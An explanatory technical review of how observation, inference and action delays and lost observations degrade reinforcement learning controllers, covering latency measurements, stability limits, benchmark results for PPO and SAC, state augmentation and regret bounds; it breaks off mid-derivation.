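# Delayed and missing observations in reinforcement learning control: how they cause failure and how controllers cope

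## What it means for a controller to see late or not at all

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller is a program that acts on a machine or a simulation of one, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher. The standard theory assumes that the program knows the machine's current state each time it chooses an action, which is almost never true on physical equipment. A camera image takes tens of milliseconds to reach the computer, computation takes more time, motors respond late, and radio links drop packets. The controller therefore acts on old measurements, and sometimes has no new measurement at all.

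Control engineers knew that delay was a problem long before anyone used neural networks to control robots. Alves Neto (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* that even a small delay can destabilise an otherwise stable system. Learned controllers are especially vulnerable because they often learn in simulators, and Liotet (2023) notes in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* that simulations typically omit delay.

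### The control loop and its vocabulary

A controller repeatedly measures, decides and acts. Each cycle is called a control step, and the controller chooses one action per step. The program that decides is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment.

The state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. For a walking robot, it holds the position and velocity of the body and of every joint. An action is the agent's output at a control step, such as a set of motor torques. After each step the environment returns a reward, a number that might increase with the distance covered and decrease with the energy spent. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent knows into an action, and it is usually a neural network. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of a run's rewards, with later rewards discounted: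 r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

The underlying mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a policy that observes the present state needs no memory. When observations are delayed, the policy does need memory. If the newest measurement is three steps old, the present state depends on the measured state and on the three actions chosen since then, called pending actions, whose effects the agent has not yet seen.

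In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. For example, a single camera image shows where a ball is but not how fast it moves. The agent can then keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the current state given everything received so far. Late measurements create an unusual kind of partial observability. Liotet notes that in an ordinary POMDP the agent usually never learns the true state, whereas under delay it may well receive the exact past state, but too late to act on it directly.

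Many algorithms in this field are actor-critic methods, which train two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return that will follow, which guides the actor's improvement. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) learns from fresh experience and clips each update to keep the policy from changing much at once. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for varied actions. The usual test tasks are to make simulated robots run, hop or walk in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simulation ordinarily pauses while the policy computes, so researchers add the delays in these experiments themselves.

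### Where the time goes in one cycle

*PhyAI* (2026) divides the path from sensor to actuator into five stages: observe, transfer, queue, inference and actuate. Observing covers sensor exposure, readout and data preparation. Transfer moves data between the machine and the computer that runs the policy, queueing is the wait for that computer to become free, and actuation is the handover to the low-level controller. Three broader terms group these stages. Observation delay is the time between a state occurring and the agent receiving a measurement of it, inference delay is the time the policy takes to compute an action, and action delay is the time between choosing an action and its taking effect.

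Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, measured the whole path on a miniature car whose camera streams images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, where a neural network picks the steering and speed. They timed 528 images from capture to motor, in milliseconds:

| Stage | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
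| Camera capture to host computer | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| Image decoding | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Waiting in the host's queue | 13.0 | 26.3 |
| Neural network | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Command to the car | 3.4 | 65.6 |
| Command to motor | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Whole path | 59.5 | 118.7 |

(The stages do not add up to the last row, because each row has its own median and percentile.)

The network accounts for 2.5 of the 60 ms, and an image waits five times that long to be processed. The command link adds little delay at the median, but one command in twenty takes more than 65 ms, and the slowest complete path took 308 ms.

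With larger policies, computation accounts for more of the delay, but the other sources remain. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed a two-armed robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and a written instruction into an action chunk, a sequence of future actions from one computation. Inference took 61.6 ms. Images reached the computer about 50 ms after they were actually acquired, and the arm needed another 15.3 ms to follow a command, for a total of roughly 127 ms before any queueing or network transfer. Wu and colleagues then cut inference to 22 ms, but the other 66 ms remained. Observation delay may also differ between sensors. The robot's joint readings were about 26 ms old on arrival, half the age of the images. Delay can be large even without a policy. On *Physical Atari* (2026), a platform where a robot plays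 video games through a camera and a real joystick, the response time was about 165 ms without counting any neural network.

Theoretical work measures delay in control steps, so a delay given in milliseconds has to be converted. A controller that chooses 50 actions a second has a control step of 20 ms, so a delay of 60 ms is 3 steps. At step 10, the latest state it has is from step 7, and the actions it chose at steps 7, 8 and 9 are still pending. When the delay is not a whole number of steps, the usual practice is to round up. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) does this with the sum of the times for observing the state, computing the action and applying it.

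The same 60 ms can be a different number of control steps on another machine. The miniature car repeats its latest command 50 times a second, but its network chooses a new one only 10 times a second, so 60 ms is less than one control step. If a paper reports good results "at a delay of ten steps", the delay could be a fifth of a second or a full second, and without the control rate a reader can infer little about hardware from the step count.

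Rounding delays to whole control steps also hides some of their effects. The robot arm policy in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes 10 actions a second and moves smoothly with a total latency of about 40 ms. When the researchers slowed inference from 5 ms to 60 ms, total latency rose to about 95 ms, still less than one 100 ms control step, but the arm jittered and performance fell substantially. Liotet treats such fractional delays as a separate case.

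For choosing actions, only the total length of a constant delay matters, not where in the loop it arises, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*. Most theory therefore studies observation delay alone. Liotet mentions a small exception. If the state arrives late but the reward arrives on time, the reward carries some information about the present state.

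### Constant, random, out of order, lost

Under constant delay, every measurement is equally old. This is the simplest case, and most of the theory assumes it. Some real links have nearly constant delay. For example, half of the car's images reached the host within 27.4 ms and 95 percent within 30.6 ms. A delay-aware method uses knowledge of the delay when it chooses an action, while a delay-unaware method treats the delayed measurement as the current state. A delayed measurement that the agent treats as current is a stale observation.

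Under random delay, the age varies from one measurement to the next. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the measurement from step τ as becoming available at step τ + d, where d is drawn at random for each measurement. At any step, the agent may receive one measurement, several at once, or none.

Random delay can also make measurements reach the agent out of sequence. Lee and colleagues give an example where the state of step 1 arrives at step 3, the state of step 3 arrives at step 4, and the state of step 2 arrives only at step 5. If each measurement is a full state, the Markov property makes the state of step 2 useless once the agent has the state of step 3. If each measurement is partial, the late one may matter a good deal. For example, it takes two successive images to work out a ball's speed. Karamzade and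 colleagues therefore call out-of-sequence arrival innocuous in an MDP and critical in a POMDP. Many methods avoid the issue by assuming that measurements arrive in order.

Observation loss means that a measurement never arrives, leaving a permanent gap in the record that a late measurement would eventually have filled. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) models this by having each measurement arrive with some probability, independently of the others. Engineers often choose between delay and loss. For example, the camera on the miniature car uses a transmission protocol that never resends, so a late image is dropped instead of holding up the ones behind it.

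Observations can also be lost in software. The car's recording pipeline was set to 10 images a second but delivered 7.5 to 7.9. Couto and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to how their software selected images, since the radio lost only about 1 percent of commands. The longest gaps between images in individual sessions ran from 0.4 to just over 1 second, so they advise that any program using the images read the timestamps rather than assume a fixed interval.

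### Wrong timestamps

That advice works only if the timestamps are right. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a radar packet that arrives at 1.030 s with a timestamp of 1.000 s. An estimator that treats the packet as if it were measured at 1.030 s shifts the measurement by 30 ms and biases its estimate of the present. To avoid this, the estimator can keep a short buffer of past estimates and apply the packet at 1.000 s.

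A common timestamping error is to write the stamp too late in the chain. If a detector stamps its output when it finishes processing, the record omits the processing time and every measurement looks fresher than it is. *Decision Age* (2026) therefore calls for recording the instant at which the sensor sampled the physical state. Disagreement between clocks adds another error. Couto and colleagues reconciled the clocks on the camera, the car and the host, getting the camera's to within 0.6 ms. Even so, when they filmed a millisecond counter on a screen, they measured a camera-path delay of 65 ms instead of 27 ms. The difference of about 37 ms includes the screen's own lag, so it is only an upper bound on the exposure and readout time that the stamp misses. Wu and colleagues isolated the error more cleanly and found that the internal timestamp of their robot's camera was off by 17.7 ms from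 the true moment of acquisition. At 50 actions a second, that is nearly a whole control step of unrecorded delay.

### What the agent can detect

If a measurement is due at every step and none arrives, the agent can tell that one is missing, but not yet whether it is late or lost. Karamzade and colleagues let their agent read the timestamps of measurements that have arrived, but not the delays of those still on their way. They also assume a maximum delay, and an agent that knew this maximum could declare a measurement lost once the limit had passed. Chen and colleagues assume an easier case, in which the agent is told of each loss. Results that rest on this assumption do not carry over to a link that loses measurements without notifying the agent.

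A frozen value looks like a normal delivery because it fills the slot where a new value would go. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) compares two camera faults in robot policies: blackout, where the image turns black, and freezing, where the frame from the start of the fault repeats. A black image is conspicuous, but a frozen one looks like an ordinary picture of the workspace, and a policy that receives one image at a time has nothing to compare it with. A separate check for identical consecutive frames could catch freezing, because two exposures by a real sensor almost never match pixel for pixel. It would miss the replay of older footage, which *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, includes alongside freezing and fixed delay. In that benchmark only one of two cameras goes stale at a time, so a policy could in principle detect that the views disagree.

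A wrong timestamp is worse, because it misleads the methods that take delay into account. The receiver computes a false age, a problem that *Status Updating with Time Stamp Errors* (2025) treats as a trade-off between timeliness and credibility. When measurements carry no timestamp, Liotet calls the delay anonymous, and the agent cannot tell which of the states it holds is the newest. In 2023 Liotet knew of no reinforcement learning work on anonymous delay in observations or actions. For actions, some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because the delay depends on events after the agent has sent the action. Wikman and colleagues stress that the agent therefore cannot know at the time of choosing an action when it will take effect. The command may also get lost or arrive after a later one.

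### Late rewards and late training data

"Delayed reward" refers to two other problems. It often means sparse reward. In chess, for example, individual moves are hard to score, so the agent gets a single 0 or 1 when the game ends and must work out which moves led to that result. It can also mean that a well-defined reward for each step reaches the agent some steps late. Liotet finds that this usually slows learning without changing the agent's final performance. This makes sense because a trained policy does not need rewards to choose its actions.

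In delayed training feedback, the environment runs a policy for a whole episode and the learner gets the record only some episodes later. The running policy still has the present state at every step, so the lateness affects only the updates. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from their own setting, where the policy itself has to act on old or missing states, which they call fundamentally harder. To tell the two problems apart, one can stop all learning and run the policy as it stands. Late rewards and late training data then no longer matter, but late observations do as much damage as before.

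### Origin of the formal problem

Brooks and Leondes (1972), in *Markov Decision Processes with State-Information Lag*, studied the case where the controller learns the state one step late. Imperfect information generally breaks the Markov property, but they showed that a problem with this lag can still be analyzed as a Markov decision process. They also used the drop in average return, compared with perfect information, to measure the value of a better information system. *Markov decision processes with noise-corrupted and delayed state observations* (1999) extended the analysis to noisy observations that arrive any fixed number of steps late.

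*Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) is the usual modern reference. It distinguishes observation delay, action delay and delay in collecting costs (rewards with the sign reversed), and covers both constant and random delays. It converts a delayed problem into an undelayed one that differs only in having more states. The argument relies on the idea that an agent may collect a cost at a different step from the one that caused it, provided it discounts the cost properly. For a constant delay, each new state consists of the last observed state and the pending actions, a combination now known as the augmented state.

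## How acting on old measurements makes a controller fail

The augmented state lists the pending actions, so a delay-aware controller can account for corrections already under way. Without that record, a delay-unaware controller repeats earlier corrections when it runs. It also learns incorrectly, because it attributes rewards produced by the present state to an old state. A single object on a line can show both effects.

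### Correcting the same error again

Suppose the object's position x changes by exactly the amount u that the controller commands:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The target is position 0. The controller pushes against the position it reads, but the reading is d control steps old:

u(t) = −k · x(t−d)

The gain k is the fraction of the error that the controller tries to remove in one step. With k = 1, it tries to remove the whole error at once. If the object has been at rest at position 1 for some time before step 0, its positions are as follows.

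| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d = 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| d = 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without delay, the controller brings the object to the target in one step. With a delay of one step, its first move also brings the object to the target. At step 1, however, the controller still reads the old position, 1, and moves the object by −1 again, past the target to −1. At step 2 it reads 0 and does nothing, although the object is off target. At steps 3 and 4 it reads −1 and moves the object by +1 each time, which takes it past the target again, to 1. The object repeats this six-step cycle forever.

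With a delay of two steps, the controller reads the original error of 1 three times before it reads any result of its own actions. It subtracts 1 each time, so the error goes from 1 to −2. Each swing is larger than the one before, and by step 17 the object is 14 units from the target.

A lower gain avoids this. Levin and May showed in 1976 that the position settles at the target exactly when

0 < k < 2 sin(π / (2(2d+1))),

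a result that Kipnis and Komissarova (2006), in *Stability of a Delay Difference System*, restate and extend. The upper limit is 2 without delay, 1 for a delay of one step and 0.618 for two. It falls to 0.095 at 16 steps. A gain of 1 is therefore exactly on the limit at d = 1, which is why the object neither settles nor flies off.

The formula comes from substituting the second equation into the first, which gives x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d). A trial solution x(t) = zᵗ, where z may be a complex number, satisfies this when zᵈ(z − 1) = −k. The motion dies out if every such z has a size below 1, which holds for small positive k. As k grows, some z eventually reaches size 1, so that z = e^(iω) for some angle ω. The two sides of zᵈ(z − 1) = −k then have the same size when 2 sin(ω/2) = k. Their directions first match when dω + ω/2 + π/2 = π, which gives ω = π/(2d + 1). Putting that angle into the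 size condition gives the limit, k = 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, proves that the values of z on this boundary move outward as the gain increases, so a still higher gain never restores stability. At the limit, the motion turns through the angle ω at each step, so the oscillation repeats every 4d + 2 steps, or six steps for d = 1, as in the table.

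A stable controller may still overshoot many times before it settles. To approach the target without oscillating when readings are d steps old, it needs a gain of at most dᵈ/(d+1)^(d+1), which is 0.25 for a one-step delay and 0.148 for two steps. Berezansky and Braverman (2009) quote this condition for delays of one step or more in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*. At the maximum gain, the remaining error eventually shrinks by a factor of d/(d+1) per step, so it halves each step when d = 1 but loses only about 6 percent per step when d = 16. With a long delay, a controller that treats old readings as current must correct errors slowly to remain stable.

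Running the control loop faster hardly helps. At 50 actions a second, a delay of 60 ms is 3 steps, and the limit on the gain is 0.445 per step, or about 22 per second. At 200 actions a second, the same delay is 12 steps, and the limit is 0.126 per step, or about 25 per second. Quadrupling the control rate allows corrections only about an eighth stronger, because measurements of each action's effect still arrive 60 ms late.

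Unlike the object on the line, a balanced pole or a walking robot does not stay where it is when nobody pushes it. We can represent such systems by letting the position grow by a factor a > 1 at every step, so that x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t). Without delay, a gain of k = a cancels the error however large a is. With a delay of d steps, the stability region that Kipnis and Komissarova give for this equation ends at a = 1 + 1/d, and beyond that no gain stabilises the system. The error's growth per step must therefore stay below 100 percent for a delay of one step, 50 percent for two steps and about 6 percent for 16 steps. This limit applies to a controller that multiplies the latest reading by a fixed number. A controller that remembers its pending actions can do better, since here it could calculate the present position exactly.

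### Learning from mismatched records

In the example so far, somebody chose the gain. A learning controller has to find its own behaviour from experience, which delay corrupts. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC, which can learn from the actions of older policies, store records in a replay buffer. Each record holds an observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. The critic uses a record to move its value estimate for that observation and action towards the reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next observation.

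When observations arrive d steps late, every value in the record is correct, but the record pairs the state from d steps earlier with the reward and transition from the present state.

In the run with d = 1, suppose the reward is minus the distance from the target after the move. At step 0 the controller reads 1 and moves by −1. The object is at 1, so it lands on the target and the reward is 0. At step 1 the controller again reads 1 and moves by −1, but the object is now at 0, so it lands on −1 and the reward is −1. The buffer then contains the same observation and action with two different rewards, and a critic that receives only the observation and action can do no better than average them.

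Step 2 produces a worse record. The controller reads 0 and does nothing while the object sits at −1, so the record gives a reward of −1 for staying still at the target. The next observation in the record is −1, as if a resting object had jumped. At step 5 the same thing happens on the other side, and the recorded position jumps from 0 to +1. According to this data, an object left alone at the target moves away in a random direction. The critic therefore assigns a low value to the target, where the controller is supposed to keep the object. The actor adapts to that error because it learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The error also spreads, because the critic uses its estimate for one observation as part of the training target for another.

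Both effects occur together when an algorithm trains on a delayed system. Alves Neto lists the usual symptoms as slow convergence, oscillation and unsafe exploration. Unsafe exploration matters most on hardware, where a half-trained policy that swings as in the bottom row of the table can break the machine.

### What benchmarks have measured

Much of the early evidence comes from Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They built a suite of simulated tasks with nine adjustable real-world difficulties, including delay. They trained two of the strongest algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, to swing up a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Observations or actions arrived up to 20 steps late and rewards up to 100 steps late. Each algorithm ran for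 30,000 episodes on five random seeds.

Returns fell as delays grew. Observation and action delays reduced returns by similar amounts, as expected if only the total delay matters for choosing actions. Reward delay had much less effect, and on most tasks returns dropped significantly only near 100 steps. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that the learner can still credit a late reward to the action that earned it. The humanoid was the exception. Its returns fell quickly, which they attribute to its harder credit assignment. These results partly qualify Liotet's finding that late rewards usually slow learning without changing final performance, because under a fixed training budget, slow enough learning also produces a worse final policy.

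Dulac-Arnold and colleagues left out PPO and SAC to limit the environmental impact of their experiments. Four years later, *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) still described delay as a prevalent problem that researchers often overlook.

DelayBench, a newer benchmark, covers both algorithms. It adds a fixed observation delay of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps to eight standard simulated tasks. López and Cruz (2026) used it in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, while DelayBench's own paper was still in preparation, and tabulated results for five delay-unaware algorithms. For every combination of algorithm, task and delay, they trained 20 policies from different random seeds and tested each one over 20 episodes under the same delay it was trained with.

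To summarise robustness in one number, López and Cruz fit a smooth falling curve to the returns and rescale it so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the return of the best single episode by any algorithm at any delay. The score is the curve's average height between delays of 0 and 16 steps, called the area under the curve (AUC). Multiplying the AUC by 16 converts it to a number of delay steps. For example, a policy that scored 1 up to a delay of 4 steps and 0 after that would have an AUC of 0.25.

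| Task | PPO, no delay | SAC, no delay | PPO, AUC | SAC, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −1068.7 | −156.7 | 0.112 | 0.182 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1000.0 | 1000.0 | 0.215 | 0.023 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 8589.9 | 9319.8 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Reacher | −4.7 | −5.6 | 0.701 | 0.509 |
| HalfCheetah | 1942.3 | 5282.5 | 0.144 | 0.034 |
| Hopper | 1964.0 | 3247.0 | 0.095 | 0.034 |
| Walker2d | 1528.6 | 3581.5 | 0.102 | 0.013 |
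| Swimmer | 66.9 | 46.3 | 0.313 | 0.198 |

Without delay, SAC matches or beats PPO on six of the eight tasks, but across the range of delays, PPO scores higher on six. The reversal is clearest on the inverted pendulum, where the policy has to balance a pole on a cart. Both algorithms reach the maximum return of 1000 without delay. SAC's AUC of 0.023 is what a policy would get by scoring perfectly up to a delay of less than half a step and zero beyond it, while PPO's AUC corresponds to about three and a half steps. On the three tasks for which López and Cruz plot full curves, SAC's performance has dropped sharply at a delay of 4 steps.

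The AUC reflects both how well an algorithm performs without delay and how well it tolerates delay. PPO beats SAC on Reacher and Swimmer even without delay, so its higher AUC there may have little to do with delay. PPO barely learned Pendulum, so its low score on that task doesn't show how it copes with delay. The evidence for PPO comes from the inverted pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, where SAC does better without delay but PPO has the higher AUC.

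"More robust" is relative, since neither algorithm has an AUC above 0.5 on any task except Reacher, in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target. On Hopper and Walker2d, where a robot has to stay upright, PPO's AUC is about 0.1, and on the double pendulum neither algorithm gets above 0.04. This difference between tasks fits the stability limit for growing errors, because an arm that waits for fresh information stays roughly where it is, whereas a hopping robot falls over. HalfCheetah fits less well because its scores are low even though its body cannot easily fall.

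In principle, an agent could avoid nearly all of this loss. Wikman and colleagues note that standard simulated tasks of this kind have deterministic physics, so the best achievable return is the same with or without a constant delay. An agent that knew the physics could calculate the present state from the old one and its pending actions. The low scores therefore reflect how badly standard algorithms handle old information more than any loss the delay makes unavoidable. For this reason, Wikman and colleagues add random noise to the actions in their own tests, which makes the present state uncertain.

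### Why PPO holds up better than SAC

López and Cruz repeat the usual explanation that PPO's clipping limits the harm a misleading batch of experience can do, but their results do not isolate this effect. A2C, an older on-policy algorithm without clipping, scores below PPO on all eight tasks both with and without delay, so its lower scores under delay may have nothing to do with clipping.

How each algorithm evaluates an action may matter as much. PPO relies largely on the rewards that followed the action. With common settings (a discount of 0.99 and a weighting parameter of 0.95), the weight on rewards falls by about 6 percent with each later step, so the evaluation draws on roughly 17 steps of real rewards. Under delay, those rewards still result from choosing that action on that old reading, so if they are high on average, the choice was good however old the reading was. SAC depends much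 more on its critic, which learns from single transitions on the assumption that each observation and action are enough to predict the next observation. That assumption is false under delay, as the example of the object on the line showed.

If this explanation is right, repairing SAC's critic should recover much of the loss. López and Cruz tested this with a variant of SAC whose critic also receives the true state once it has arrived, but only during training. The actor still gets the delayed state. The AUC rose on six of eight tasks, including from 0.18 to 0.63 on Pendulum and from 0.03 to 0.24 on HalfCheetah, where it passed PPO. On Hopper it stayed at about 0.03, and on Walker2d it rose only from 0.013 to 0.033, both about a third of PPO's score. Mismatched records therefore explain part of SAC's weakness, but something else matters more on the tasks where the robot can fall. Perhaps a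 policy acting on one old reading cannot keep the robot balanced.

### Policies that meet delay only after training

When a policy trains without delay and meets it only on hardware, delay does not affect its training data, so any drop in performance comes only from acting on old information. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods that aim to make policies robust to disturbances, tests this case by training each policy under normal conditions, freezing it, and then disturbing the system. Its Hopper chooses an action every 8 ms. The delay tests make observations late by 2 to 4, 4 to 8 or 8 to 16 ms, or hold actions back by one step. The program interpolates between past observations, so a 3 ms delay is not rounded up to a whole step.

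In one test by Chen, Hu and colleagues, delaying the Hopper's actions by just one or two steps (8 to 16 ms) cut the score of their strongest methods by about two thirds. They explain that a late action during a balancing gait makes the robot fall, whereas on another task it might only slow the movement. The miniature car and the two-armed robot had delays several times longer, but neither has to balance on one leg.

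The method that coped best with late execution was a version of SAC trained with randomly varied gravity, body shape and motor strength, but no delay. This goes against a simple rule that PPO is the more robust algorithm. SAC may be weak mainly when it learns from delayed experience, and a policy it learns without delay may tolerate delay fairly well. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from a single task and the extra variation in training may explain most of the tolerance.

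Chen, Hu and colleagues also tested a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot controlled at 50 actions a second, with its actions arriving 20 to 80 ms late. The two policies with the highest returns kept the robot up for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of these episodes. SPiDR, a method that penalises actions whose safety is uncertain, kept it up most often. Its training included a range of disturbances, among them action delays of 20 to 60 ms, which may explain part of its advantage.

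## Turning a delayed problem back into a solvable one, and what delay costs in principle

An agent that remembers its pending actions can turn a delayed problem into an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can in principle solve. The new problem is much larger, though, and its best policy may still achieve less reward than a policy with access to the current state, because remembering actions does not reveal the random events since the last measurement.

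### The augmented state

When every measurement arrives d steps late, the augmented state at step t consists of the last observed state and d pending actions:

I(t) = (s(t−d), a(t−d), a(t−d+1), …, a(t−1))

Once the agent chooses a(t) and the next measurement arrives, the augmented state becomes

I(t+1) = (s(t−d+1), a(t−d+1), …, a(t−1), a(t)).

At each step, the oldest pending action drops out of the augmented state I(t) and the newest one joins the end. Only s(t−d+1) is uncertain, and its probabilities depend on s(t−d) and a(t−d), which are both in I(t). The probabilities of the next augmented state therefore depend only on the current augmented state and action, which is the Markov property.

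The reward needs converting too, because it depends on the present state, which the agent has not seen. One option is to average the reward over the belief. Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021), in *Revisiting State Augmentation methods for Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Delays*, point out that this takes on the order of d·S² operations each time, where S is the number of states. Crediting the reward for a state when that state becomes visible, which is the late cost collection of Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, takes less computation. This changes the best achievable total reward but not the best policy.

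For the object on a line, where x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the augmented state gives the present position exactly:

x(t) = x(t−d) + u(t−d) + … + u(t−1)

If a controller adds its pending moves to the last observed position and moves the object by minus the sum, the object reaches the target in one step, whatever the delay. With d = 1 and the object at rest at position 1, the controller moves it by −1 at step 0. At step 1 the controller still observes position 1, but it adds the pending −1, gets 0 and does nothing. This avoids the six-step cycle from the previous section, and the object reaches the target as quickly as it would without the delay.

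Now let a random disturbance w(t), with mean zero and variance v, push the object at every step, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t). The controller can still add up its own actions, but the disturbances since the last measurement are missing from the sum. When its next action takes effect, d of these unseen disturbances have already moved the object and one more is on its way. If the controller aims for the target as well as it can, the object lands at

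x(t+1) = w(t−d) + … + w(t),

which has variance (d+1)v. No controller can do better on average, because nothing it has received carries any information about those d+1 disturbances. Without delay the variance is v, so each step of delay adds another v.

In a system where errors grow, old disturbances grow too. With growth of 10 percent per step and a delay of 10 steps, the best possible variance is v(1 + 1.21 + 1.21² + … + 1.21¹⁰), or about 34v, compared with 11v for the object that stays where it is. This is still much better than the delay-unaware controller. At this delay, a controller that multiplies the latest reading by a fixed gain can no longer stabilise the system once growth reaches 10 percent.

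### The size of the new problem

A finite problem with S states and A actions has S·Aᵈ augmented states at a constant delay of d steps. With 20 states and 5 actions, a delay of 4 steps gives 20 × 625 = 12,500 augmented states, and a delay of 10 steps gives about 195 million. If the delay can be anything from 0 to 4 steps, the agent needs augmented states for each possible delay, 15,620 in all.

Better algorithms cannot remove this growth in general. Planning means computing the best policy when all the probabilities and rewards are known. Walsh, Nouri, Li and Littman proved in 2007 that planning under constant delay is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false, no algorithm can solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Walsh and colleagues also found that planning takes polynomial time when the system is nearly deterministic,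 because the agent can then predict the present state almost perfectly and has few possibilities to consider.

A neural network can take the augmented state as input instead of using a table with an entry for each one. Nath and colleagues note that this input grows only linearly with the delay, because each extra step adds one more action. This makes augmentation practical, but the hardness result still holds, since a network is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

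### How much experience learning takes

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities has to learn them by acting. Its performance while learning is usually measured by regret, the total return it loses over K episodes compared with running the best available policy from the start. In their 2023 work on impaired observability, Chen and colleagues bounded the regret for delayed observations in problems with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and rewards of at most 1 per step.

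In their model, each state and its reward arrive a random number of steps late, and the delay may depend on the state and action. Measurements arrive in order, with at most one new measurement per step. The delay can therefore grow during an episode but never shrink, because catching up would require receiving more than one measurement in a step. This means the theorem doesn't cover a radio link that clears a backlog after a period of poor reception. When the episode ends, the agent receives everything still outstanding, which it can learn from but can't use to choose actions in that episode.

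Treating the problem as a general POMDP would not help, because the known efficient methods for POMDPs need recent observations that reveal the present state well. Under delay, every observation describes the past.

If the agent learned about each augmented state separately, having 625 times as many states would mean about 25 times as much regret, because regret usually grows with the square root of the number of states. Chen and colleagues avoid this by learning only the original system's one-step transition probabilities and the distribution of the delays. In the example with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent has 100 state-action pairs to learn about instead of 62,500. Each time it tries an action in a state, it learns something that applies to every augmented state beginning with that pair.

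After each episode, the algorithm updates its counts of transitions and delays and uses them to estimate the augmented problem. It adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried state-action pairs to encourage exploration. It then works backwards from the last step to find the best action in every augmented state, and runs that policy in the next episode. The number of augmented states affects the regret bound only through its logarithm, which is proportional to the delay. The backward calculation still has to cover every augmented state, so the algorithm saves data but not computation.

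With D standing for the maximum delay plus one, so that D = 1 means no delay, the algorithm's regret is at most about

D^(5/2) · √(H³SAK),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that barely grows with K. Chen and colleagues cap D at H, because a state that arrives after the episode cannot influence any action in it. This lets the theorem cover delay distributions with very long tails. They also prove that for any learning algorithm there is a problem with constant delay on which its regret is at least

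H · √(DSAK) / (72√2),

provided that episodes last at least 2D steps and there are enough of them. Both bounds depend on S, A and K in the same way, but they differ by a factor of about D²√H. For D = 5 and episodes of 100 steps, that factor is 250.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the true value lay above their lower bound. Lee and Jamieson (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Strategy for Delayed Observations in Online Reinforcement Learning*, instead lowered the upper bound. Their algorithm also uses the augmented state and an exploration bonus, and its regret is about H√(DSAK), where D is now the maximum delay. They prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. When D doubles, keeping the average loss per episode fixed takes 32 times as many episodes under the 2023 bound, but only twice as many under the 2026 bound.

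The two results may not describe quite the same problem. Chen and colleagues let the transition probabilities change from one step of an episode to the next, and they cite √(H³SAK) as the best possible regret for that case even without delay. Lee and Jamieson's formula gives a smaller regret whenever the delay is shorter than the episode, so their result presumably covers a narrower class of problems, such as those where the probabilities stay the same throughout an episode. If so, part of the √H improvement comes from that restriction.

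The older lower bound is also weaker evidence about delay than it looks. Its proof uses a problem in which the agent can wait for up to D steps before entering a tree of choices, and one combination of entry time, branch and action slightly raises the chance of a reward. A larger D means more entry times to search. But the best policy in this problem earns the same with or without delay, so an agent that saw everything immediately would face the same search. Lee and Jamieson describe their result as the first rigorous proof that learning needs less data when delays are shorter.

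In all these bounds, regret compares the learner with the best policy that also cannot observe the current state. A learner can therefore have almost no regret and still perform badly if the delay makes good performance impossible. Regret does not measure the return lost in this way, and more experience does not reduce that loss.

### What the best policy loses

The lost value is the difference between the best return with the present state and the best return without it. Chen and colleagues bound it by a sum over the steps of an episode, with two terms for each step. One compares two averages under the belief b:

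E_b[max_a r(s,a)] − max_a E_b[r(s,a)]

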